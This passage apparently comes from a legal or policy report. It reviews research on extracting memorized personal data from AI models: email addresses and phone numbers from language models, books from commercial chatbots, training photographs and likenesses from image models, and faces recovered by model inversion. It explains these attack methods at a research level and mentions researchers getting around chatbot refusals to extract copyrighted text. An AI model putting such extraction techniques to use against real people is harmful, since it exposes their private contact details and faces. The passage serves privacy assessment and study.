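Researchers have known for years that language models can reveal such details. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered personal details word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, according to *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, another team extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI did not build either model to give out contact details. Newer experiments show more clearly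 how often this happens, whose details are revealed, and how much the person asking must already know.

### How researchers measure extraction

To test whether a language model has memorized a passage, researchers usually split the passage in two. They give the model the first part, the prefix *p*, and check whether it produces the second part, the suffix *s*. The chance that it does so is the product of the chances of the suffix's tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which depends on everything before it:

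P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | p, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Suppose a running club's web page ends with a runner's phone number, and the number consists of four tokens. Given the rest of the page, the model assigns the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance that it produces the whole number is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.324, or about 32 percent. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Here, ten attempts give a 98 percent chance of producing the number at least once.

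An older test gives only a yes-or-no answer. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) defines a sequence as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when the software always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the third token of the runner's number had a probability of only 0.01 because the model favored different digits there. The older test would find no leak. But if the software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, each attempt would have about a 0.65 percent chance of producing the whole number, and about 460 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. The person asking would also get hundreds of wrong numbers and might have no way to tell which one was the runner's.

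The results also depend on the source of the prefix. Researchers often use real training text, which an outsider may not have. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats tests with real training text as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and attacks without it as a loose lower bound.

### Memory or a good guess

A model can also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. They did the same with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended.

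With a ten-token suffix, the model completed 7.54 percent of the passages from its training data. The comparison passages implied a rate of 1.84 percent for text it had never seen, so chance predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With a 50-token suffix, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, so longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorization.

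Some extraction methods fail this comparison completely. An earlier team had searched for short prompts that made a model produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this successfully with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The same method also made the model produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after Meta had finished training it.

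Cooper and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for "extractable memorization". The model must give the text a higher probability than it gives comparable text outside the training data, and someone must be able to obtain the text in a realistic number of attempts. A passage that fails the first condition may still be in the weights, because a different prompt might make the model produce it.

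A phone number or an email address is about as long as the ten-token suffixes in the Wikipedia test. Digits are harder to predict than prose, but an email address that combines a person's name with an employer's is easy to guess. A test of personal data that includes only people from the training set therefore cannot show whether the model memorized the data or guessed it.

### From famous books to one phone number

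The most dramatic results involve books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models that the researchers could run themselves, so they could control how the software picked each token. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it showed that Llama 3.1 70B could generate entire books almost word for word from just a short opening.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried four commercial models through their developer interfaces, without access to weights or token probabilities. In August and September 2025, they asked each model to continue a book from its opening lines and kept asking for more. They counted only long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8 percent of the text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from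 OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Google and xAI models complied with a direct request, but the researchers had to get around refusals by the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

These figures show what is possible rather than typical. The researchers mostly chose books that the open-weight study had found heavily memorized, yet most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. All four models date from 2025, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service by the end of November that year.

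Counting only exact matches can understate the risk, because a page with three wrong words is still recognizable. Cooper and colleagues compared exact and approximate matching on *The Da Vinci Code*, using Llama 3.1 70B. Someone who made 100,000 attempts per passage could extract 12.3 percent of the book exactly, or at least 18.7 percent if each 50-token passage may differ by up to five tokens.

In the same experiment, the researchers found evidence that the model had memorized far more of the book, about 68.5 percent. They set the probability threshold for memorization using a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. But the weakest memorized passages cannot be extracted in practice. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, the highest threshold they found for any book, extracting a passage would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.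 Much of the memorized text would therefore not count under the European anonymity test unless someone found a better way to extract it. The amount memorized varies greatly between books. Cooper and colleagues found almost no evidence of memorization for *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data.

Even if a model can reproduce passages from Harry Potter, it may not reveal the runner's phone number. Copies and quotations of the novel are all over the web, while her number may be on only one page. Each extracted passage of a book can serve as the prefix for the next, but someone who wants her number has to find a prefix that elicits it. Small errors also matter more in a phone number, because changing one digit makes it someone else's.

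A phone number's short length makes it easier to extract than a long passage. The probability of a suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the model outputs a four-token number 66 percent of the time and a 50-token passage only 0.5 percent of the time. The risk to personal data therefore has to be measured separately from the risk to long passages.

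### Email addresses and phone numbers

Much of the research on personal data uses the Pile, a public collection of training text, and models from the research group EleutherAI, several of which were trained on the Pile. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) confirmed by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) in the Pile. They gave EleutherAI's Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and had the models continue it with the most probable tokens.

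The largest model Subramani and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6 percent of the items exactly. For email addresses, the rate was nearly 20 percent. The percentages for phone numbers work out to 6 of 142, too few to say much about phone numbers in general. They describe no check on how much of each item could be guessed from the preceding words.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, assumed an outsider who knows much less and sees only the model's replies, not its weights or token probabilities. They prompted GPT-J, an EleutherAI model with six billion weights, 5,000 times with an email header with every field blank. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different real email addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile.

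The researchers checked every address against the training data, which matters because models freely invent addresses. The 374 addresses were only 7.5 percent of the address-like strings in GPT-J's replies, though that count leaves out any real addresses from other parts of the Pile. Prompts made from the first words of real Enron emails produced 413 addresses, not many more than the blank headers did. Real text helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

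An outsider can thus get real people's contact details without knowing whose to ask for. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-J may not have memorized every address and may have produced some by following a common pattern, such as first name, last name and "@enron.com". They count such an address as a leak either way, because it exposes a real person's contact details. But if the model built the address from a pattern, removing that person's emails from the training data might not have prevented the leak.

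Nazare and colleagues tested newer models on web text from the Pile. Given 200 tokens of context, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B completed 329 of 4,695 email addresses (about 7 percent) and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers (about 13 percent). Meta has not confirmed that it trained the model on those passages.

They also translated the prompts. The largest model they tested from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family produced 59 to 69 percent as many email addresses in French, Italian, Spanish or German as in English. Rewording the English prompts cut the number of addresses to roughly a quarter or a third. Nazare and colleagues conclude that models can retrieve memorized details across languages as long as the content stays close to the original. But a faithful translation also keeps the names and organizations that someone could use to guess an address. Phone numbers can't be guessed from a name, and the same Qwen model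 produced only about a fifth as many of them in French, Italian and Spanish as in English, and under 4 percent as many in German.

### How much the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the guessing explanation directly in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, and their results are the best evidence against large-scale leakage. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from a public web dataset, then gave models trained on that dataset the 100 tokens before each address or number.

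Their measure of overlap is the longest run of characters that the prompt and the correct answer share, divided by the length of the answer:

c(s, p) = length of the longest shared run ÷ length of s

A score of 0 means the prompt and the answer share nothing, and a score of 1 means the whole answer is already in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a fax number, 555-014-7824, and the answer is the phone number 555-014-7823. Ignoring hyphens, the two numbers share the first nine of their ten digits, so the overlap is 0.9. For an email address, Luo and colleagues score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, ignoring endings such as ".com", and average the two scores weighted by length. The address maria.lopez@runclub.org would score 1 if the prompt mentioned both Maria Lopez and RunClub.

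The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers. The correct answers were mostly the easy ones:

| | Completed exactly | Average overlap when correct | Average overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighboring extension that differed by a digit or two. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the model produced the right email address in fewer than 0.1 percent of attempts, and most of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses built from the name.

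A model could have memorized an address that contains its owner's name, so high overlap does not prove that it guessed. Stronger evidence of guessing comes from 16,826 further examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model completed these addresses about as often as the ones it was trained on. If memorization had made much difference, the model should have completed the addresses from its training data more often.

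Overlap does not explain a few cases. The 13-billion-weight model completed one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with an overlap of 0.33. Most of a phone number is hard to guess, so the model may have memorized these two, but two cases among tens of thousands of prompts suggest a small risk to any one person.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models general requests for lists of addresses or numbers. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, a success rate of about 0.3 percent for each. They consider this negligible and note that the results included generic addresses such as "info@". The rate is low, but 2,074 is still a lot of phone numbers. Some of the matches may be coincidence, because a model that writes hundreds of thousands of plausible numbers will produce some real ones.

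The study covers only models with at most 13 billion weights, whose training was spread over 61 or more languages, and other experiments show that larger models often reveal more. The completion test selected only the most probable tokens, so it would miss a number that a model produces once in 500 attempts. Luo and colleagues did not examine the weights, use attacks designed for personal data, or test fine-tuned models. Their result is good evidence that earlier counts were inflated, but weaker evidence about what a determined person could get from a much larger model.

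The Enron result and this one seem to conflict because they concern different data. A blank header contains no name to copy, so overlap with the prompt cannot explain the 374 addresses, although knowledge of Enron's address format can explain some. Contact details in the Enron emails also recur far more often than those of most people on the web, because signatures reappear in every reply. GPT-J completed 333 of the Enron addresses that Luo and colleagues tested, or 0.95 percent. The average overlap for those was 0.77, lower than for the multilingual model, so memorization could have played a larger part.

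### What repetition does

Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often each Enron address and phone number occurred in the training data. They then pooled 315,000 replies from seven models and checked which addresses and numbers appeared in them.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
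| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The risk barely changes over the first few repetitions and then rises steeply. This increase is also evidence of memorization, because how often an address occurs would matter less if the model only followed the company's address format.

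If the runner's address is on one page, her own risk is probably low. But a one in 600 chance is not negligible across a large dataset, and Subramani and colleagues estimate that email addresses occur about 12.6 million times in the Pile. The risk is higher for someone whose details appear at the foot of every page of a website, even if she never chose to be widely known. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training.

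### What model size does

The Pythia models allow a fair comparison of sizes because EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order. With blank headers, the model with 160 million weights produced 6 real Enron addresses, the one with 410 million produced 88, and the one with 1.4 billion produced 263. The largest of these models was about nine times the size of the smallest and revealed more than 40 times as many real addresses. A larger share of the addresses the larger models wrote was real, so writing more addresses does not fully explain the increase.

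Memorization rose less regularly with model size in other tests. Subramani and colleagues found that the Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights completed the same share of email addresses, and phone numbers showed no clear trend. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the rate for email addresses rose only from 0.75 percent with 1.3 billion weights to 1.08 percent with 13 billion. Larger models generally seem to memorize more, but these results do not support a precise forecast for a commercial model many times larger.

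### What fine-tuning does

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on conversations with patients, the data may be more sensitive than anything on the public web.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, simulated this with medical and legal questions from Reddit. They assigned the questions to invented people with names, email addresses, home cities and birth dates, and added follow-up conversations that used those details. Because the people were fictional, the original model could not have been trained on information about them. The attacker in these tests knew a person's name and sometimes more, and could see token probabilities, which many chatbots do not show.

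Knowing only a name, the attacker included the correct email address among its 50 best guesses for 15.9 percent of people in the medical dataset. The rate was already 7.9 percent with the original model, before fine-tuning, because some addresses resemble names. For birth dates, the rate rose from zero to 0.2 percent after fine-tuning, and to 2.6 percent when the attacker had the person's record with the identifying details removed. A leaked or badly anonymized record could therefore help someone recover the details its holder had deleted.

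Furukawa and Oprea attribute the increase over the original model to memorization of individuals. Part of the increase may instead come from the model learning during fine-tuning what addresses in the dataset usually look like and which cities are common, which would improve its guesses even about people it never saw. A comparison with invented people left out of the training set would separate the two effects. This objection applies less to birth dates, for which the increase was small.

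Model size mattered here too. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning did not raise the success rate for email addresses in a model with 3 billion weights, but it raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points in one with 7 billion and by 13.8 points in one with 14 billion. Most of the invented people appeared only a few times, and these small amounts of repetition had no consistent effect, which agrees with the flat part of the Enron table.

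The researchers also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which outsiders can use only through an online interface. The interface shows the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which was enough to raise the share of email addresses recovered within 50 guesses from 5.5 to 13.2 percent. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore does not remove the risk if its interface exposes these probabilities.

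### Finding out whether someone was in the data

Most methods of membership inference look for signs that a model finds a text unusually easy to predict.

Luo and colleagues tested eight methods for detecting whether a passage was in a model's training data, using passages in 25 languages that contained email addresses. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the methods would pick the training passage about 50 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When Luo and colleagues set them to wrongly flag only 1 percent of outside passages, the methods identified fewer than 2 percent of the training passages in the 13-billion-weight model. These results apply to large web datasets, and a model trained repeatedly on a small set of medical records could behave differently.

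Makhlouf and colleagues also study membership inference, but on products that look up documents in a database before answering. A successful inference shows that a document is in the database, and the operator can delete that document without changing the model's weights.

Extraction is better evidence that a developer used someone's data, but most people will not be able to produce it because models do not memorize most records strongly enough. A failed test also does not show that the developer did not use their data.

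## Do image models retain the faces they were trained on?

A phone number that a language model produces is either right or wrong. Faces are harder to check, because a drawing can show someone recognizably without matching any photograph in the training data. Suppose several developers trained models on the runner's race photograph. Her face could persist in those models in three ways:

1. An image model could redraw the photograph almost exactly.
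2. A model could connect her name with her appearance. It could then draw new pictures of her when someone types the name, or give the name when someone supplies a picture.
3. Someone could work backwards from a face recognition model, which normally takes in a picture and returns a name, to an image of her face.

### Near-copies of training photographs

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for near-copies of training pictures in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open-weight diffusion model. They took the captions of the 350,000 training pictures with the most duplicates and generated 500 images from each caption. Each image starts from different random noise, so the results normally differ. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a copy and compared those images with the training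 data.

They measured the distance between two images *a* and *b* from their *n* color values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

d(a, b) = √[((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²) ÷ n]

The researchers counted an image as a copy if its distance from a training image was 0.15 or less, where 0 means identical. They found 94 copies this way and raised the total to 109 by inspecting images by eye. A recognizable person was the main subject of 58 percent of the extracted images. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced an almost exact copy of the evangelist's Wikipedia portrait.

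This works out to about one caption in 3,200, even among the most duplicated pictures. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures instead, they recovered none. They recovered more from Google's larger Imagen model, including 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones. Those three each appeared only once in the training data, so a photograph can be at risk even if it is on a single website.

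Developers have since trained models on data with fewer duplicates. Exact copies are much rarer in such models, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). But removing duplicates misses pictures that differ in only one part. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found that newer systems still produced "template verbatims", which keep a training image largely intact. He extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, among others.

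Evidence on later models is limited. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3 with 500 prompts known to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found no significant memorization. But they warn that each version may memorize different pictures and that nobody has compiled a list of memorized images for the newer models, so Stable Diffusion 3 may still reproduce images that this test did not cover.

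Most of the detailed work in 2026 still concerns version 1.4. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) point out that earlier studies counted copies without an error rate. They compared 61 images that the model was known to have memorized with control images, and confirmed 36 of the 61 while limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent. A variant of the test that looks for occasional copying confirmed 46.

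The researchers also trained small diffusion models from scratch on tiny pictures. With 200 training pictures, 401 of 500 outputs were copies. With 500 training pictures, the number of copies fell to 103, and with 1,000 there were almost none unless training ran longer. A running club that trains a model on 200 photographs of its members may therefore face a much higher risk of the model copying them than the maker of a general model would.

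Someone can also find copies of training images without knowing any captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, partly covered an image with noise, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove the noise, and repeated this with the result thousands of times. In one run, the image became a room with a yellow chair and stayed that way for over 2,000 rounds. The room came from a template that many online shops use to display artworks. The method requires control over the noise, which anyone with a copy of the weights has. The main examples are rooms, logos and stock photographs, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often portraits would appear.

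Another design, the autoregressive image model, leaks more in some tests. It builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models the first part of training pictures and recovered 698 images from one, 36 from another and 5 from the third. The pictures came from ImageNet, a general collection of labeled photographs, and an attacker would already need part of each picture, so the results tell us more about the design's potential to leak than about the risk to faces.

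### Drawing a person from a name

When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable picture of him that matched no training image and so did not count as a copy. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why preventing copies does not prevent recognizable likenesses. If pictures of a person make up a share α of the training data, and the model's outputs differ from that data by at most δ in total, then at least a share α − δ of its random outputs will show that person. α may be large enough to matter for a film star, but for the runner, who has one photograph among billions, it is almost certainly smaller than δ, so the formula guarantees nothing.

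Whether a model can draw less famous people has to be tested. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, from celebrities to people whose pages hardly anyone reads. For each real name they made up a similar one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They then had four models each draw every name four times: SDXL-Base, its faster version SDXL-Turbo, and two versions of Flux, a model family from 2024.

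Their test needs no photograph of the person. It relies on the fact that a model that knows a face tends to draw the same face each time, while a model that doesn't know it invents a new one. To compare the drawings, the researchers used ArcFace, a separate face recognition model, which turned each face into an embedding of 512 numbers. The dispersion δ (unrelated to the δ above) is the average squared distance of the *k* embeddings *e* from their mean *ē*:

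δ = (‖e₁ − ē‖² + … + ‖eₖ − ē‖²) ÷ k

Here is an invented example with only two numbers per face:

| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Drawing 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Drawing 3 | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Drawing 4 | (0.96, −0.28) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Mean | (0.98, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Dispersion | 0.04 | 0.55 |

For the unfamiliar name, the squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 0.85, 0.25 and 0.85, which average 0.55. The made-up names in the study had a similar average dispersion of 0.58 on SDXL-Base.

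Low dispersion can be misleading because some models draw nearly the same generic face for any unfamiliar name. The researchers added a second score that measures how closely a name's average face resembles the average face for any other name. Close matches suggest that the face is generic, since a real person's face should have none.

They used the two scores to predict how closely the drawings resembled the real person, and to separate real names from made-up ones. For the first task, the table gives R², the share of the variation in resemblance that the scores predicted. For the second, it gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the test ranks a random real name above a random made-up one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

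| Model | R² | AUC, all names | AUC, better-known half | AUC, less-known half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least-known tenth of the names, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to guessing. For the less-known half, the AUC was clearly higher. Some of the difference may come from the made-up names, which produced slightly more varied faces than random combinations of ordinary first and last names did. A real name could then look familiar by comparison even if the model had never learned the face.

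The lower R² for Flux has two possible causes. One is that Flux may have retained fewer faces. When prompted for the actress Casey Wilson, the SDXL models produced images that scored above 0.37 for similarity to her photograph, while Flux's images scored below 0.07. The other is that Flux varies its faces less, which weakens the dispersion score whether or not the model has retained the person's face. Users have speculated that Flux's developer removed names from the training captions, but nobody has confirmed this.

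The result for the least-known tenth is reassuring for private individuals, most of whom have fewer captioned photographs online than anyone with a Wikipedia page. If the runner's name accompanies only one photograph, a model like SDXL will probably generate a face that isn't hers. However, the study included only public figures and measured fame by Wikipedia page views. An estate agent whose name and portrait appear on hundreds of property listings may have no Wikipedia page views, but a model may have been trained on her face often enough to reproduce it.

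She could check by running the test on her own name, without uploading a photograph. Alper and colleagues advise against treating any single name's result as conclusive.

### Choosing a name for a face

An earlier experiment found that a model can learn to connect a name with a face from very few pictures. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, studied CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Many image generators use part of CLIP to interpret prompts. The "identity inference" test works as follows:

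1. The tester collects up to 30 photographs of a person and a list of 1,000 names, including the right one.
2. The tester puts each name into a caption such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
3. For each photograph, CLIP selects the caption that fits best, and the tester notes which name wins most often.
4. The tester repeats this with 21 caption templates. If the right name wins with at least one of them, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data.

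The researchers added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities to a dataset of 2.8 million images and left out 100 others, so they knew whom the test should find. With 75 photographs per person, the test found more than 95 percent of those included and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8 percent of those left out. With ten photographs per person, it found about two thirds of those included, and with only one, it still found 24.9 percent in one of the models.

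That last figure is less reassuring for the runner than the drawing test, but her photograph would usually be in a much larger dataset. On models that others had trained on 400 million images, the test identified at least 69 percent of 144 people who each appeared fewer than 300 times. It produced no false alarms, but the researchers could check this on only eight people because they struggled to find public figures who were not in the data. Choosing among 1,000 names is also easier than drawing a face from nothing, so CLIP may pick the right name for someone whose likeness an image generator could not produce.

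### Fine-tuning on private photographs

Even if a general model wasn't trained on a person's photographs, someone can fine-tune a copy of it on them. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) considered a scenario in which someone collects a target's photographs from social media, writes descriptions that include the target's name, and fine-tunes an open-weight model on both. They did this fine-tuning with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Their test of names covered ten people with about 25 pictures each, some of which were kept out of the training data.

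The fine-tuned model identified the person in 94 percent of tests when prompted only to describe the picture, and in 95 percent when asked about the person directly. The tests included so few people that these rates are weak evidence of how well the model could find a stranger in a crowd. They do show that fine-tuning an existing model on a few photographs is enough for it to identify someone in a small group.

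A test based on intended use applies to someone who deliberately uses a model to name a person in a photo. But a user who asks the model to describe a holiday picture and gets back a name had no intention of identifying anyone, so the test wouldn't cover them.

The researchers also tried to protect people by altering their photographs in ways too small to see. When they altered every training photograph, the success rates fell to 2 and 7 percent. When a fifth remained unaltered, the rates were still 51 and 66 percent. The runner could alter the pictures she posts herself, but not the ones that race organizers have already put online.

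### Working backwards from a recognition model

Suppose a gym trains a model to recognize its members at the door and then deletes their photographs. The model cannot draw, but for any picture it calculates a probability that the picture shows each member. Model inversion, which Hintersdorf and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, uses those probabilities to recover a face. In its basic form:

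1. The attacker starts with a blank or random image *x*.
2. The model calculates the probability P that *x* shows the runner.
3. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would change P.
4. The attacker adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises P, and repeats the last three steps until P is high.

This is like training in reverse, because the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. With a step size η, each adjustment is:

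x ← x + η ∇ₓ log P(runner | x)

The gym's model can also assign a high probability to many images that look like static or a blurred mask. Later methods avoid these by searching only among realistic faces. The attacker takes a face generator trained on other people and adjusts its input until the gym's model assigns a high probability that the resulting face is the runner's. These pictures look far more convincing, but the generator supplies much of the detail, so a sharp image with realistic skin is not evidence that the gym's model stored one.

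Hintersdorf and colleagues distinguish attacks that recover a specific training picture from attacks that recover a "class representative", a face typical of everything the model learned under one label. If the gym used thirty photographs of the runner, an attack of the second kind might produce a face that her friends would recognize but that matches none of the thirty. If a couple shared one membership, the face might be a blend of the two people. To recover a real photograph, the attacker would also have to recover the details that vary from picture to picture, such as the angle of her head and the wall behind her.

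This form of inversion requires a model that outputs a score for each person. Image generators don't output such scores, although CLIP's score for how well a name fits a picture could in principle serve the same purpose.

### Real people in synthetic face datasets

Some developers train face recognition models on computer-generated faces to avoid using photographs of real people. But the generators learned from real faces. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) checked whether those faces reappear in six synthetic datasets. They used a face recognition model to compare every synthetic picture with every real picture used to train its generator, then had several people inspect the most similar pairs.

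The researchers found real people's faces in all six synthetic datasets. Some pictures were close to the original photograph, and others showed the same person in a different pose or light. The makers of one dataset, DCFace, had already removed faces that were too similar to the training data, but the researchers still found matches in it.

No one knows how often image models leak faces from their training data. The recognition model matched almost every synthetic face to someone in the real data, even at a setting that should wrongly match only one pair in 10,000. Accidental matches could account for this, because comparing 100,000 synthetic faces with 100,000 real ones gives 10 billion pairs, about a million of which would match by accident at that rate. The researchers therefore counted only pairs on which all their human judges agreed. They also discarded pictures of children, whom both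 people and software find hard to tell apart. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that the closest real match for most synthetic faces was not very similar, which suggests that leaks are the exception.

Models retain traces of a whole dataset more reliably than individual faces. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 recognition models, each on a different synthetic dataset. Using only the models' embeddings, they identified the right synthetic dataset every time. In 6 of the 11 cases, they also identified a real dataset used to build the generator; random guessing among the seven candidates would have been right in about two. This method could help show where a developer's data came from, but it does not show whether the runner was in it.

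### What counts as face geometry

The Texas statute protects a "record of hand or face geometry", and none of these experiments was designed to find one. They measured likeness in different ways, which affects how useful their results would be in court.

| Finding | What measured the likeness | What it suggests about face geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | Pixel comparison and human inspection | The output is in effect a photograph, from which software could measure a face |
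| New drawings from a name | A separate recognition model | For well-known people, the weights hold enough to draw a measurable likeness |
| Names chosen by CLIP or LLaVA | The model itself | The model can tell people apart, but may also rely on hair, age or clothing |
| Model inversion | The recognition model under attack | The weights reflect a person's features, perhaps blended from many pictures |
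| Synthetic faces | A separate recognition model and human judges | A dataset without real photographs can still contain a real person's features |

The clearest records of face geometry in the drawing study are the ArcFace embeddings, which the researchers made themselves. ArcFace would produce the same kind of numbers from a passport photograph or an oil painting. If "record" is read more broadly, to cover anything from which someone could recover the measurements, SDXL may contain a record of Jodie Foster's face but probably not of the runner's.

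The similarity scores are also more reliable for some groups than for others. When Alper and colleagues asked people to rate drawings of 100 celebrities, the ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.74 for White celebrities but only 0.36 for Asian ones. A court that relied on such software could miss a likeness that an acquaintance would recognize.

CLIP and the fine-tuned LLaVA avoid this difficulty because they link a face to a name without a separate recognition model. A plaintiff could argue that they must represent facial features to do so. But a correct name does not show which features the model used. A caption model that recognizes someone by a red beard and a hat has not necessarily recorded the geometry of the face.

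Synthetic data could create liability that a developer doesn't expect. A company that deletes its real photographs and sells face measurements from the synthetic ones may believe the measurements describe no real person. If one synthetic face closely matches the runner's, the company could be breaking the Texas limits on sale without knowing she exists.

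## Can general image models recognize people without being built to?

A model might recognize the runner in new pictures even if its developer left her photograph out of the training data and only wanted the model to match pictures with captions or outline the objects in a scene. How well such models recognize people therefore affects how much a purpose test would miss.

### How software compares two faces

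Face recognition software turns each face into an embedding, then measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of embedding *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the software turns the runner's race photograph into (3, 4) and her passport picture into (4, 3). Both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. Another woman's picture becomes (5, 0), and its similarity to the race photograph is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.9, the software accepts the first pair as a match and rejects the second.

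A lower threshold would accept more genuine matches but also more strangers, so testers report two rates together. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the software accepts as matches, and the true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it accepts. Testers usually fix the false match rate, often at 1 percent, and compare true match rates. Random guessing would then give a true match rate of 1 percent too.

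### Forty-one models without face training

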